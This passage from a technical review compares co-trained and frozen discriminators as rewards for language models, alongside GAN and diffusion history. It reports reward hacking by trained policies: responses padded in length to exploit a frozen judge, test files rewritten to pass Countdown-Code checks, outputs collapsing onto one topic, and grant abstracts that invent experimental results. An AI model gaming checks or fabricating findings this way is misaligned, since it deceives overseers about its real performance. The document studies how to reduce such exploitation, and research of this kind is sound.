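Much of this progress depends on fast simulation. Kostrikov and colleagues report that GAIL can learn from as few as 200 expert steps but may need up to 25 million steps of its own, which would take a real robot more than 14 days of continuous operation at 20 steps per second. Their method reduced the number of steps by a factor of about ten on average. Tuning is harder to move out of simulation. Orsini and colleagues chose settings using the true reward, which is usually unavailable when people use imitation learning.

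Language models need no physical simulator, since the text written so far is the state. Survival bias can still appear if each token earns a reward and the model decides when to stop. Fanconi and colleagues avoid this by dividing a response's total reward by its length, so a constant added to every token's reward has the same effect on long and short responses. They tried giving rewards at every token, at regular intervals, or only at the end of a response. Rewarding only the end worked best in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset.

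The reward in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) is log D, which is always negative, but each response receives it only once, so the formula doesn't directly favour short responses. The discriminator takes eight features as input, including helpfulness, topic and length, so the policy can't learn to match the human examples in ways that these features don't capture.

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, observe that adversarial imitation has mostly fallen out of favour since large language models arrived. They trained a model to accompany live melodies with chords, adding a discriminator reward based on GAIL's formula to a task reward that measured how well the chords fitted the melody. With the task reward alone, the model repeated a few simple chords. The discriminator's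 reward made the accompaniment more varied while keeping it in harmony with the melody.

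## Language models trained against frozen and co-trained judges

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained language models against judges that kept learning to tell the model's answers from reference answers. Two of the groups also trained a model against a frozen judge, so their results are the most direct evidence on whether continuing to train the judge stops the policy from exploiting it. The others compared the co-trained judge with a verifiable reward or combined the judge with another reward.

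### One discriminator, frozen or co-trained

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the responses of a larger "teacher". The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary model that returns only text, so the students couldn't learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each word. The students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, trained on 200,000 prompts from chatbot conversations, each paired with the teacher's response.

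In Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), Chi and colleagues start the discriminator as a copy of the student with an extra output that scores a whole response. The discriminator trains with the usual loss for a reward model, except that the teacher's response always counts as the preferred one. The student trains on the discriminator's score with GRPO, while the discriminator keeps training on the student's latest responses.

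For the frozen version, they fine-tuned a student on the teacher's responses for one pass through the data, trained a discriminator on that student's outputs for two passes, and then stopped updating the discriminator. A student trained against it began to exploit it after about 300 steps. The student's responses grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536, whereas the teacher's test responses averaged 329. Length may have been an easy cue for the discriminator, because most fine-tuned students wrote slightly shorter responses than the teacher. If it had learned to associate longer responses with the teacher, it would keep rewarding length once frozen.

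Chi and colleagues report that training with the co-trained discriminator ran for thousands of steps without signs of exploitation. Their standard run has about 2,400 steps, and the first third is a warm-up. Co-training limited the growth in response length but did not prevent it. The students' responses averaged between 372 and 439 tokens on the main test set, 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's.

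This is the cleanest comparison available, because both versions used the same kind of discriminator and the same data. However, the frozen discriminator had learned to recognize only one student. A reward model trained on human preferences between many kinds of response might last longer, but this experiment didn't include one.

### GAD's scores and their weak points

Another language model, GPT-4o, measured quality by writing its own answer to each test prompt and then rating the student's answer against it. The table gives the average ratings on the main test set, where the teacher scored 51.7.

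| Student | Before distillation | Fine-tuned on teacher's responses | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD beat fine-tuning for every student, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. In almost all comparisons, human annotators preferred GAD's responses on more than half of the prompts and the other model's on fewer than 30%. The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, yet scored lower, so copying the teacher's wording doesn't explain GAD's advantage.

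Chi and colleagues chose their models in a way that makes the scores harder to interpret. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and picked the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose responses had an acceptable length. Picking the best of dozens of checkpoints by the reported measure tends to inflate the result (the optimizer's curse), and the length rule could exclude checkpoints where exploitation had begun. The rating prompt also asked GPT-4o to consider the level of detail, which may favour GAD's longer responses.

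In the warm-up, the student learns from the teacher's responses while the discriminator learns to tell the two models apart. The 7-billion-parameter student needed both parts to reach its score of 50.8. Without the student's part, it scored 49.7, which Chi and colleagues attribute to the discriminator recognizing the student too easily. Without the discriminator's part, it scored 49.0, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning, because a discriminator without warm-up gave little useful feedback.

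A larger discriminator didn't help either. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the smallest Qwen student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

### Reference answers as the only reward

Reinforced Adversarial Learning gives the judge the prompt and the final answer but hides the policy's written reasoning. Bou and colleagues tested it on three tasks with checkable answers, and withheld the checks from training:

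- multiplying two four-digit numbers
- Countdown-Code, where a model has to combine three or four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target and write it into a Python file, next to a test file that it could also alter
- a chemistry task, which asks for a molecule's formula, given its structure in a text notation called SMILES

The policies had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters respectively. The table gives accuracy for multiplication and chemistry. For Countdown-Code it gives an average reward, which includes 0.2 for a readable program that fails its test.

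| Training signal | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Judge and verifiable reward multiplied | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Judge of the policy's size | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| Larger judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

The larger judge had 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other tasks. Its small lead over the verifiable reward is within the margin of error on multiplication and Countdown-Code, but its lead in chemistry is clear.

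The formula for the optimal discriminator shows why a policy can learn arithmetic from a judge. Each multiplication has one correct product, and only that product appears among the references. If the policy gives it with probability q, the optimal judge scores the correct answer 1/(1 + q) and every wrong answer 0. The correct answer scores 0.91 at q = 0.1 and 0.51 at q = 0.95. It always ranks above wrong answers, even at q = 0.95, where the optimal judge distinguishes references from generated answers with only about 52% accuracy.

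The real judges gave a one-token verdict without written reasoning, so they may not have been able to check every digit. But their scores tended to be lower for answers farther from the true product, particularly with larger judges. A binary verifiable reward, by contrast, gives the same score to an answer that is off by one and an answer that is far off.

Partial credit may also explain the chemistry result. If a policy answers a prompt correctly 5% of the time, all eight responses in a group are wrong 66% of the time. When all eight are wrong, a binary reward gives no learning signal, but the judge can still rank them. Bou and colleagues found that substantially more groups gave a learning signal with the judge than with the binary reward.

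In chemistry, however, plain fine-tuning on the references beat every reinforcement-learning method, with an accuracy of 0.945. Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less there. They tested the fine-tuned models with reasoning switched off because the references contain none. This probably also contributed to the models' near-total failure in multiplication. An adversarial judge is therefore most useful when the answer requires intermediate work that the references don't show.

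Several details weaken the claim that reference answers alone are enough. The judge's prompt for Countdown-Code lists the rules of a valid solution, and the multiplication prompt describes reference answers as exact products. A program had already checked the Countdown-Code references and removed faulty ones. Bou and colleagues trained the adversarial models for longer than the verifiable-reward models, and reported each model's best score on the held-out problems.

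### How large the judge has to be

In Countdown-Code, policies trained by smaller judges stopped improving or got worse. The 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the verifiable reward's results, and the 32-billion-parameter judge matched them after 4,000 steps, training a policy about one-nineteenth the judge's size. In multiplication, judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters nearly matched the verifiable reward's results after 2,000 steps and fully matched them by 3,000.

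These results seem to contradict GAD, where larger discriminators didn't help. The accuracy gate in Reinforced Adversarial Learning, which GAD lacks, may explain the difference. The tasks also differ: more capacity helps a judge recognize wrong answers in arithmetic, but in open-ended chat it may mainly help detect small differences in style. Neither study varied judge size with and without a gate, so the gate explanation remains untested.

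### A frozen judge and 125 abstracts about oysters

Bou and colleagues trained a policy with 8 billion parameters against a frozen judge. The policy's prompt only instructed it to write a plausible research abstract, without mentioning that all 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial language model. It received one real and one generated abstract, and its prompt included the fact that the real ones were biomedical. The policy earned a reward of 1 if Haiku mistook its abstract for the real one and 0 otherwise.

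The reward rose steadily while the abstracts became more alike. By the end, 125 of 128 dealt with the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. The wording varied, but the topic was environmental toxicology, which didn't count as biomedical in the evaluation. With a co-trained judge of 14 billion parameters, almost all abstracts became biomedical. Their variety in meaning fell at first, then returned to about its starting level.

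The collapse fits the theory that a fixed score gives a policy no reason to stay varied, but freezing was not the only difference between the two runs. Haiku, the frozen judge, was a different model from the co-trained one. It gave binary verdicts on pairs instead of scoring single abstracts, and it had never trained on the reference collection. A fairer test would freeze a copy of the 14-billion-parameter judge partway through training.

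The co-trained run was also uneven, with a sawtooth reward that climbed when the policy found a feature that misled the judge and dropped when the judge learned to recognize it.

### Grant proposals that people couldn't identify

In their largest experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a policy with 32 billion parameters to write abstracts for proposals to the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH), given only a title. The judge had 235 billion parameters. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and tried to pick the generated one. The fooling rate is how often they picked the real one, so random guessing would give 50%. The human evaluators held or were studying for a doctorate in a biomedical field.

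| Model | Fooled people | Fooled five language models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Policy after adversarial training | 55% | 35% |
| Same policy before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

People could no longer identify the trained policy's abstracts, but language models often could. The fooling rate among language models rose from at most 4% to 35%, which is stronger evidence that training worked than the change among people. The rate among people rose by only 11 points, to 55%, and that figure has a margin of error of 9 points.

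The three commercial models were at a disadvantage because they had no training on NIH abstracts for this task. The same policy fine-tuned on those abstracts is a fairer comparison. It reached only 4% with the language models, and Bou and colleagues report no human test of it.

### Co-trained judges combined with another reward

In VARL, Damani and colleagues multiply the discriminator's score by a verifiable reward, so the score counts only for outputs that pass the verifier. The table compares this method with training on the verifier alone.

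| Task and measure | Before | VARL | Verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, programs that pass all tests | 50% | 65% | About the same as VARL, with much larger edits |
| Stories, wins against human stories | 2% | 22% | Slightly more wins, but less varied stories |
| Countdown-Code, truly correct solutions | 20% | 60% | Cheating in over 96% of cases |

The story task also tests frozen judges, because its "verifier" is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that compares each generated story with a human one. When trained on this frozen judge alone, the policy gave more than half of its stories an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten or overly descriptive, which almost never happened with the other methods. Adding the co-trained discriminator brought the frequency of these features closer to that in human writing. Damani and colleagues used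 a different and stronger model, GPT-5.5, to decide which stories won, which reduces the risk that the wins merely reflect Gemini's preferences.

The verifier in Countdown-Code was deliberately flawed so that a policy could pass by rewriting the test file. A policy trained on this verifier alone almost always cheated, and KL penalties of two strengths didn't prevent the cheating. Damani and colleagues explain that a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one, so a penalty computed token by token is nearly the same for both. With VARL, cheating rose at around step 30 and then fell to about 1%.

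Multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them can make honest attempts earn more than cheating. Suppose the discriminator scores a cheating answer at 0.05 and an honest one at 0.5, and the policy solves 20% of the problems honestly. Adding the rewards gives cheating 1.05 and honest attempts an average of 0.7, while multiplying them gives cheating 0.05 and honest attempts an average of 0.1. In the experiments, adding the rewards worked about as well as multiplying them for bug fixing but much less well for Countdown-Code.

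In the music study described earlier, Wu and colleagues add the two rewards instead. Their task reward comes largely from learned models, and a KL penalty wasn't enough to stop the policy from exploiting it with repetitive chords. The discriminator receives only the chords, so it can detect monotony but can't assess whether the chords suit the melody. They update it only while the policy's average reward from it is above 1, which corresponds to a score of about 0.63. They tested the system in simulation and in live sessions with 12 expert musicians, and report faster adaptation and a greater sense of control for the players.

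### Why a discriminator alone worked in one study and not the other

Damani and colleagues' discriminator, used on its own, didn't raise accuracy in bug fixing and barely raised it in Countdown-Code. Bou and colleagues got large gains on Countdown-Code using only a judge, but the two set-ups differ in several ways.

| | Discriminator-only version of VARL | Reinforced Adversarial Learning |
|---|---|---|
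| Policy | 3 billion parameters | 1.7 billion |
| Judge | Same size as the policy | 1.7 to 32 billion |
| Judge's input | Both program files | The expression, and whether the test file changed |
| Cheating examples among the references | 10% | None |
| Length of training | One pass, about 117 steps | Thousands of steps |

Training time is a likelier cause than the size of the judge, which can't be the whole explanation because even the policy trained against the 1.7-billion-parameter judge improved a good deal. After 4,000 steps, Bou and colleagues' policy had gone through the training problems about 17 times. A judge probably learns easy cues such as layout first, and can learn to assess correctness only after the policy has matched those cues. One pass through the problems may be too short for that. Clean references and a compact input leave fewer easy cues.

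It is harder to draw conclusions about bug fixing, because Bou and colleagues didn't try it. VARL avoids the difficulty by using the verifier to judge correctness and the discriminator to judge only style.

### A critic that can declare a tie

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) present RARO, which also uses reference answers without a verifier, but its judge compares an expert's answer with the policy's and reasons in writing before it decides. They call the judge a critic, although it doesn't predict a return. A single language model acts as both policy and judge and is trained on the two roles together.

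The judge gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 when the judge picks the policy's answer instead. The judge can also declare a tie, which gives both roles a fixed reward. Suppose a tie gives the judge 0.55 and the policy 0.6, two of the values the researchers tested. When the answers are equally good, guessing gives the judge 0.5 on average, so declaring a tie is better. The policy then gets a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. Because the tie rewards add up to more than 1, the game is no longer zero-sum.

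The table gives accuracy for two mathematical tasks and, for poetry, the share of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the expert's. The Countdown task here is to make 24 from four numbers, and DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems.

| Task and model size | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
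| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | not available |

RARO nearly matches training with a verifiable reward on Countdown, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, but falls 7 to 10 points short on DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem. RARO uses the same model as policy and judge, so it can't use a much stronger judge, whereas Bou and colleagues did.

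Cai and colleagues also removed one component at a time from the smallest DeepMath model. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4% without stored past answers, to 35.9% without the judge's reasoning, and to 36.9% when the judge was given one answer at a time. Removing the tie option or using two separate models lowered it by only 2 to 3 points, little more than each result's standard deviation of 1.9 points. Without the stored answers, the policy cycled through a fixed set of ways to mislead the judge, much like a GAN's generator switching between modes.

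Training was stable on the mathematical tasks. On poetry, both roles' rewards and the quality scores on validation prompts oscillated, although the quality scores rose overall. Cai and colleagues note that some oscillation might reflect real ambiguity, because a poem can be good in several styles. Their results support co-training as a substitute for a verifier, but they didn't test a frozen judge, so the results provide little evidence about what freezing would have changed.

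### The costs of co-training

Every method here needs reference answers that show what developers want, from 5,000 biomedical abstracts to 200,000 teacher responses. Some projects, including PRIME, TANGO and AIRL-S, co-train judges that score individual steps of a model's reasoning, but Bou and colleagues point out that all three also rely on labels for whether an answer is correct.

The judge also adds computation. In the grant experiment, it had seven times as many parameters as the policy, although developers can discard it after training. RARO saves memory by using one model for both roles, but it needed more steps than training with the verifiable reward to reach similar accuracy on Countdown, because the judge has to be trained before its feedback is useful to the policy.

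A less obvious drawback of co-training is that the reward no longer has a fixed meaning. In the multiplication example, the optimal judge's score for a correct answer falls from 0.91 to 0.51 as the policy improves, although the answer is just as correct. When the reward follows a sawtooth pattern, it peaks when the policy has found a weakness in the judge. Cai and colleagues say that their judge may prefer vastly different answers at different points in training. A frozen judge's scores are comparable over time, but they can rise while the outputs get worse, as in the oyster abstracts.

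Developers therefore need another measure to decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep. Cai and colleagues chose checkpoints by their performance on validation problems, using a verifier for the mathematical tasks. Bou and colleagues also monitored accuracy with a verifier. These experiments still relied on a verifier to choose the model, even though they didn't use one for training rewards. For poems and chat responses, the verifier was replaced by another language model, which can make mistakes.

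### Resemblance and quality

When a policy fools a discriminator, its output resembles the references, but how much this reveals about quality depends on the task. In multiplication, matching the reference is the same as being correct. In distillation, the teacher is usually better than the student, so the student improves by becoming more like it. GAD's largest student scored 52.1, slightly above its teacher's 51.7. Resemblance alone can't explain that, but the choice of checkpoint or the longer responses might.

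The quality of open-ended writing needs to be tested separately. When Damani and colleagues' discriminator was the sole reward, it kept stories close to human ones but only slightly raised their win rate in comparisons. Even RARO's best poems lost to the experts' poems three times out of four. In the grant experiment, nobody asked the evaluators which proposal was better. A low fooling rate shows that people recognized a commercial model's abstracts, but they could recognize excellent abstracts as well as poor ones.

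The grant abstracts also show how rewarding resemblance can reduce quality. Bou and colleagues observed that later abstracts built more coherent arguments, with hypotheses based on preliminary findings. But the policy received only a title, so it had to invent those findings. One abstract on kidney injury, which fooled all five language models and most of the human evaluators, described successful experiments in mice. Real proposals often report such results, so a judge that compares abstracts with real ones may reward the claim, and it cannot check whether anyone did the experiments. Bou and colleagues suggest giving the policy real research results to write about and showing the judge the same results.

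## What the move from GANs to diffusion and likelihood models shows

Language-model researchers took up co-trained judges after most image researchers had moved away from adversarial training. Since 2021, the leading image generators have mostly been diffusion models, which learn without a discriminator. That history suggests an argument against learned judges:

1. Researchers gave up GANs for diffusion and likelihood models.
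2. They did so because adversarial training is unstable and misses modes.
3. Policies trained against learned judges have the same structure.
4. Such policies will therefore probably fail in the same ways.

Each step of this argument is open to doubt. Adversarial losses are still in use, several other things changed when the field moved from GANs to diffusion and likelihood models, and policies are often trained for a goal that no set of examples contains.

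### Training without an opponent

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to an image and have a network predict the noise. The noisy version of an image x is

√a x + √(1 − a) ε

where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. The loss is the squared difference between ε and the network's prediction. For example, if a pixel has the value 2, a is 0.64 and ε is −0.5, the noisy pixel is 1.3. The network receives 1.3 and the noise level, and its target is −0.5. A prediction of −0.2 gives a loss of 0.09. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of many steps.

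The image, the noise and the noise level all come from fixed distributions, so the network's outputs cannot change its later targets. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, call this a "stationary training objective".

A likelihood model learns to give high probability to real examples, with the loss −log p(x). For a language model, x is the next token of a real text. The loss is 1.39 when the model gives that token a probability of 0.25 and 6.9 when the probability is 0.001, so a model that gives low probability to a kind of text in the data has a high loss on that text. A GAN's generator trains only on its own samples. If it never produces some kind of image, its loss contains no term for that kind, and only the discriminator's scores can move it toward producing such images.

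Diffusion and likelihood models each minimize a single loss. Training can still diverge if the steps are too large, but plain gradient updates can't rotate as they do in a game.

### The results of 2021

Dhariwal and Nichol compared their diffusion model with BigGAN-deep, then the strongest GAN on ImageNet. Their main measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a classifier extracts from real and generated images; a lower FID is better. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones. The table gives results for 256 × 256 pixel images.

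| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion, guidance scale 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion, guidance scale 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Without guidance, the diffusion model covered far more of the data but had a worse FID than the GAN. Guidance uses a separately trained classifier to move the image, at every generation step, in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for the desired class. The guidance scale multiplies this push. So the model that beat BigGAN-deep here also followed another network's gradient, as a GAN's generator does, but the classifier was frozen and the diffusion model never trained against it. At a high guidance scale, recall fell almost to the GAN's level, as one would expect from following a fixed score.

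The diffusion models, even without guidance, beat the best GANs on photographs of bedrooms, horses and cats. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization* (2022) credits Dhariwal and Nichol's results with drawing wide attention to diffusion models.

More computation doesn't fully explain why the diffusion model beat BigGAN-deep. The model with an FID of 4.59 took 962 days to train on one V100 processor, compared with an estimated 128 to 256 for BigGAN-deep. But a version that generated small images and enlarged them with a second diffusion model reached an FID of 4.93 after 126 days.

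Architecture is harder to rule out. Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that GANs had been ahead partly because researchers had spent longer refining GAN architectures. So they first improved the diffusion network, lowering its FID from 15.33 to 12.19 in one set of tests on smaller images. The comparison with BigGAN-deep therefore tested a new network as well as a different training objective.

### Did instability drive researchers away?

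In Le Random's interview *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, Goodfellow recalls an early objection that training one neural network is hard enough without training a second one inside the loop. He considers this difficulty a large part of why GANs are no longer the state of the art. Methods without that complexity eventually replaced them.

Gwern disagrees in the essay *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, and attributes the move away from GANs, as of late 2022, to historical accident and fashion. Researchers who had scaled up GANs moved to other topics, and those who later wanted to scale up image models preferred other methods. Nobody had published a scaling law for GANs (a measured relation between computation and quality), so the claim that they scaled worse had little support.

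Gwern's main evidence is that BigGAN was more stable on a larger dataset. On ImageNet, which has about a million images, its training eventually collapsed. On JFT-300M, a Google dataset about 300 times as large, BigGAN's lead developer saw no divergence, even with a larger model and no extra tuning. Tensorfork, an informal group that included Gwern, later trained BigGAN and StyleGAN 2 on about 110 million mixed images, and neither diverged.

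These runs don't show that large GANs would have matched diffusion models. StyleGAN 2 produced mostly vague blobs, and Tensorfork's BigGAN had a software bug and was far from fully trained. Gwern asked other researchers for examples of failed large GANs and received none, but failed runs often go unreported. Stable training also doesn't guarantee variety. Gwern accepts that GANs favour precision over recall, but argues that most applications need good samples more than complete coverage.

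Gwern suggests that GAN training becomes unstable when the discriminator's dataset is small enough to memorize. Some of the judges co-trained with language models, described earlier, learned from only a few thousand reference answers, so they could have the same problem even if large GANs don't.

### A modern GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, tested whether the old problems remain once a GAN has a better loss and a modern network. Their model, R3GAN, scores real and generated samples in pairs. If a high score means "real", the discriminator minimizes

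−log σ(D(x) − D(G(z)))

where σ is the logistic function, and the generator tries to reverse the difference. With the classic loss, a generator can do well by moving all its samples just past one boundary between real and generated. Pairing compares generated samples with each real sample in turn, which makes it harder to ignore some of them. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that this loss has no local minima where modes are missing.

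With pairing alone, training can provably fail to converge, but adding either of the zero-centred gradient penalties, R1 or R2, makes it converge near the equilibrium. A small network was then trained on images of three digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations, like those used to test unrolled GANs.

| Loss | R1 only | R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classic GAN | diverged | 693 combinations |
| Paired | diverged | 1,000 combinations |

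In theory, either penalty is enough on its own, but the theorem covers only training that starts close to the equilibrium. R1 limits the discriminator's slope at real images. Early in training, generated images are far from real ones, and with R1 alone the slope at the generated images exploded. Adding R2, which limits the slope at generated images, fixed this. The classic GAN trained stably with both penalties but still missed 307 combinations, so variety needed a separate remedy.

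To find out how much the network mattered, Huang and colleagues rebuilt StyleGAN2 in stages, keeping the number of parameters roughly constant. The table gives the FID on 256 × 256 pixel faces after a short training run.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Without its special features and training tricks | 12.46 |
| With the new loss | 11.65 |
| With a modern residual network | 9.95 |
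| With wider, more efficient layers (R3GAN) | 7.05 |

The new loss lowered the FID by 0.81, and the new architecture lowered it by another 4.60. Huang and colleagues argue that the loss made the other changes possible because the network could now train without its old tricks. Part of the GANs' apparent weakness therefore came from outdated design.

After full training, R3GAN had an FID of 2.75 on these faces, compared with 4.98 for a latent diffusion model that runs its network 200 times per image. On 64 × 64 pixel ImageNet, its FID was 2.09, slightly better than the 2.23 of EDM, a strong diffusion model. Its recall there was 0.59, close to the 0.63 typical of diffusion models and well above BigGAN-deep's 0.48. These comparisons use published scores for models of different sizes, so they don't isolate the effect of the training method.

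Huang and colleagues haven't tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text, so their results don't show whether GANs could compete at the scale where diffusion models became dominant. Researchers have since adopted R3GAN for smaller problems. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses it to generate images of embryos.

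R3GAN's paired loss has the same form as the usual loss for a reward model, with the real sample in place of the preferred response. Generative Adversarial Distillation trains its discriminator with this kind of loss, so one of R3GAN's two remedies is already in use with language models. The other, gradient penalties, is harder to apply to them, as explained earlier.

### Matched comparisons

The fairest test of the two methods holds the network and the data constant. Kuznedelev, Startsev and colleagues ran such a test in *Does Diffusion Beat GAN in Image Super Resolution?* (2024), on the task of turning a small image into a larger, sharper one. Both models had just over 600 million parameters and learned from the same 17 million images. Training continued until human raters saw no improvement in three successive comparisons.

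Raters preferred the GAN's images to the diffusion model's 91% of the time when the input had only been shrunk, and 66% of the time when it also had blur, noise and other damage. These figures count each tie as half a win. The GAN nearly stopped improving after about 40,000 steps in each of its two training stages, while the diffusion model needed up to 620,000 steps. Enlarging an image took 0.24 seconds with the GAN and 3.2 seconds with the diffusion model. Kuznedelev and colleagues report no difficulty keeping the GAN stable.

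They also tested text conditioning, another possible reason for diffusion's success, and found that adding a caption made no visible difference to either model. But in super-resolution the input already shows what the image contains, so this is weak evidence about generating images from text, where the caption is the only guide. Gwern notes that most GANs predate the text encoders that made text-to-image systems practical. Later GANs, such as GigaGAN in 2023, did generate images from text.

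Super-resolution suits GANs because each input has only a narrow range of good outputs. Kuznedelev and colleagues didn't test whether their GAN could produce varied outputs for one input, and they suspect that mode collapse could be a problem there. Their generator trained on pixel error both before and during the adversarial stage. This gave it a fixed target, the known correct image, alongside the changing one set by the discriminator. On damaged inputs, raters preferred two larger systems built on pretrained diffusion models to this GAN about 70% of the time.

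Other comparisons suggest that size explains part of diffusion's lead. *SupResDiffGAN a new approach for the Super-Resolution task* (2025) reports that diffusion models scored below their original benchmarks when they were about as large as the GANs. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that StyleGAN-XL, with 166 million parameters, performed about as well as a diffusion model with 675 million. Huang and colleagues warn that StyleGAN-XL's discriminator contains a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, which can improve FID without making images look better to people, but the 2023 comparison included human judgements.

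### Discriminators inside diffusion models

Adversarial training is also used to make diffusion models faster. Dhariwal and Nichol's best ImageNet models ran their network 250 times for each image. Distillation trains a student network to produce a similar image in one or a few steps. If the student's only loss is squared error, it tends to average the outputs it can't tell apart. For a pixel that should be either 0 or 1 with equal probability, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.5, a grey that never occurs in the data.

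Adversarial distillation adds a discriminator that can identify the grey as fake, so the student learns to produce black or white instead. The student usually starts from a trained diffusion model, so it already produces varied images before the adversarial stage begins. This is easier than training a GAN from random weights, and it resembles training a pretrained language model against a judge.

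Related methods put the discriminator into the diffusion process itself. DDGAN uses one to train a few large denoising steps in place of many small ones. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, it generated all 1,000 digit combinations and needed only four steps per image on CIFAR-10. SupResDiffGAN needs as few as ten steps for super-resolution. Researchers therefore still use adversarial training, though no longer as the main way to learn a distribution of images.

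### Language GANs

The case against adversarial training is stronger for text. A model trained by likelihood learns to continue real text, but when it generates, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Researchers call this weakness exposure bias. GANs avoid it because their generators train on their own output. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) asked in *Language GANs Falling Short* whether this advantage made GAN-generated text better.

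They pointed out that many earlier papers measured quality but not variety. A model can raise its average quality by favoring its most likely outputs. Temperature controls how strongly it does this during generation. At temperature α, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/α and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%.

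One common benchmark used text from an artificial model with known probabilities, so researchers could calculate how likely each generated sentence was. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood; lower values mean more plausible text.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
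| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The likelihood model looks worse than every GAN at a temperature of 1, but it beats them all at 0.4 with no further training. The lowest score is the least useful because it comes at a temperature near 0, where the model writes almost the same sentence every time.

Caccia and colleagues therefore compared models across a range of temperatures. At any given level of variety, likelihood training matched or beat the GANs on quality, even though the adversarial model was given 300 trials to find good settings, six times as many as the likelihood model. They concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulties of training a GAN on discrete sequences.

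Later work changed this picture only slightly. *InitialGAN* (2022) claims to be the first language GAN to beat likelihood training without pretraining. But it is slow to train on large datasets because its generator has to write each training sample one token at a time, whereas a likelihood model can learn from every position in a text at once.

The bigger change is that recent adversarial training with co-trained judges only adjusts a policy that can already write, rather than teaching one from scratch. Both the policy and the judge usually start as capable language models trained by likelihood. Adversarial training used this way beat fine-tuning in Chi and colleagues' distillation experiments but clearly lost to it on Bou and colleagues' chemistry task.

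### When examples are not enough

Switching from a GAN to a diffusion model didn't require new data or a new goal, because both are trained to reproduce the distribution of the same images. Similarly, if a policy learns from reference answers, developers can fine-tune it on those answers. But training a policy to give its examples high probability isn't enough if it has to do better than them. In the earlier example where 10% of the reference essays are excellent, an ideal likelihood model also writes excellent essays only 10% of the time.

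Preferences can provide the missing direction, sometimes without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, for example, applies likelihood training directly to preference pairs. This raises the question of why anyone should train a reward model first, since it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, direct training and reinforcement learning on a learned reward model lead to the same policy. If the reward model can represent exactly those scores that are log-probabilities under some policy, the reward that best fits the data is R(y) = log π̂(y), where π̂ is the policy that direct training would find. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the formula given earlier makes the best policy's probabilities proportional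 to exp(R(y)), which equals π̂(y), so reinforcement learning reaches the same policy less directly.

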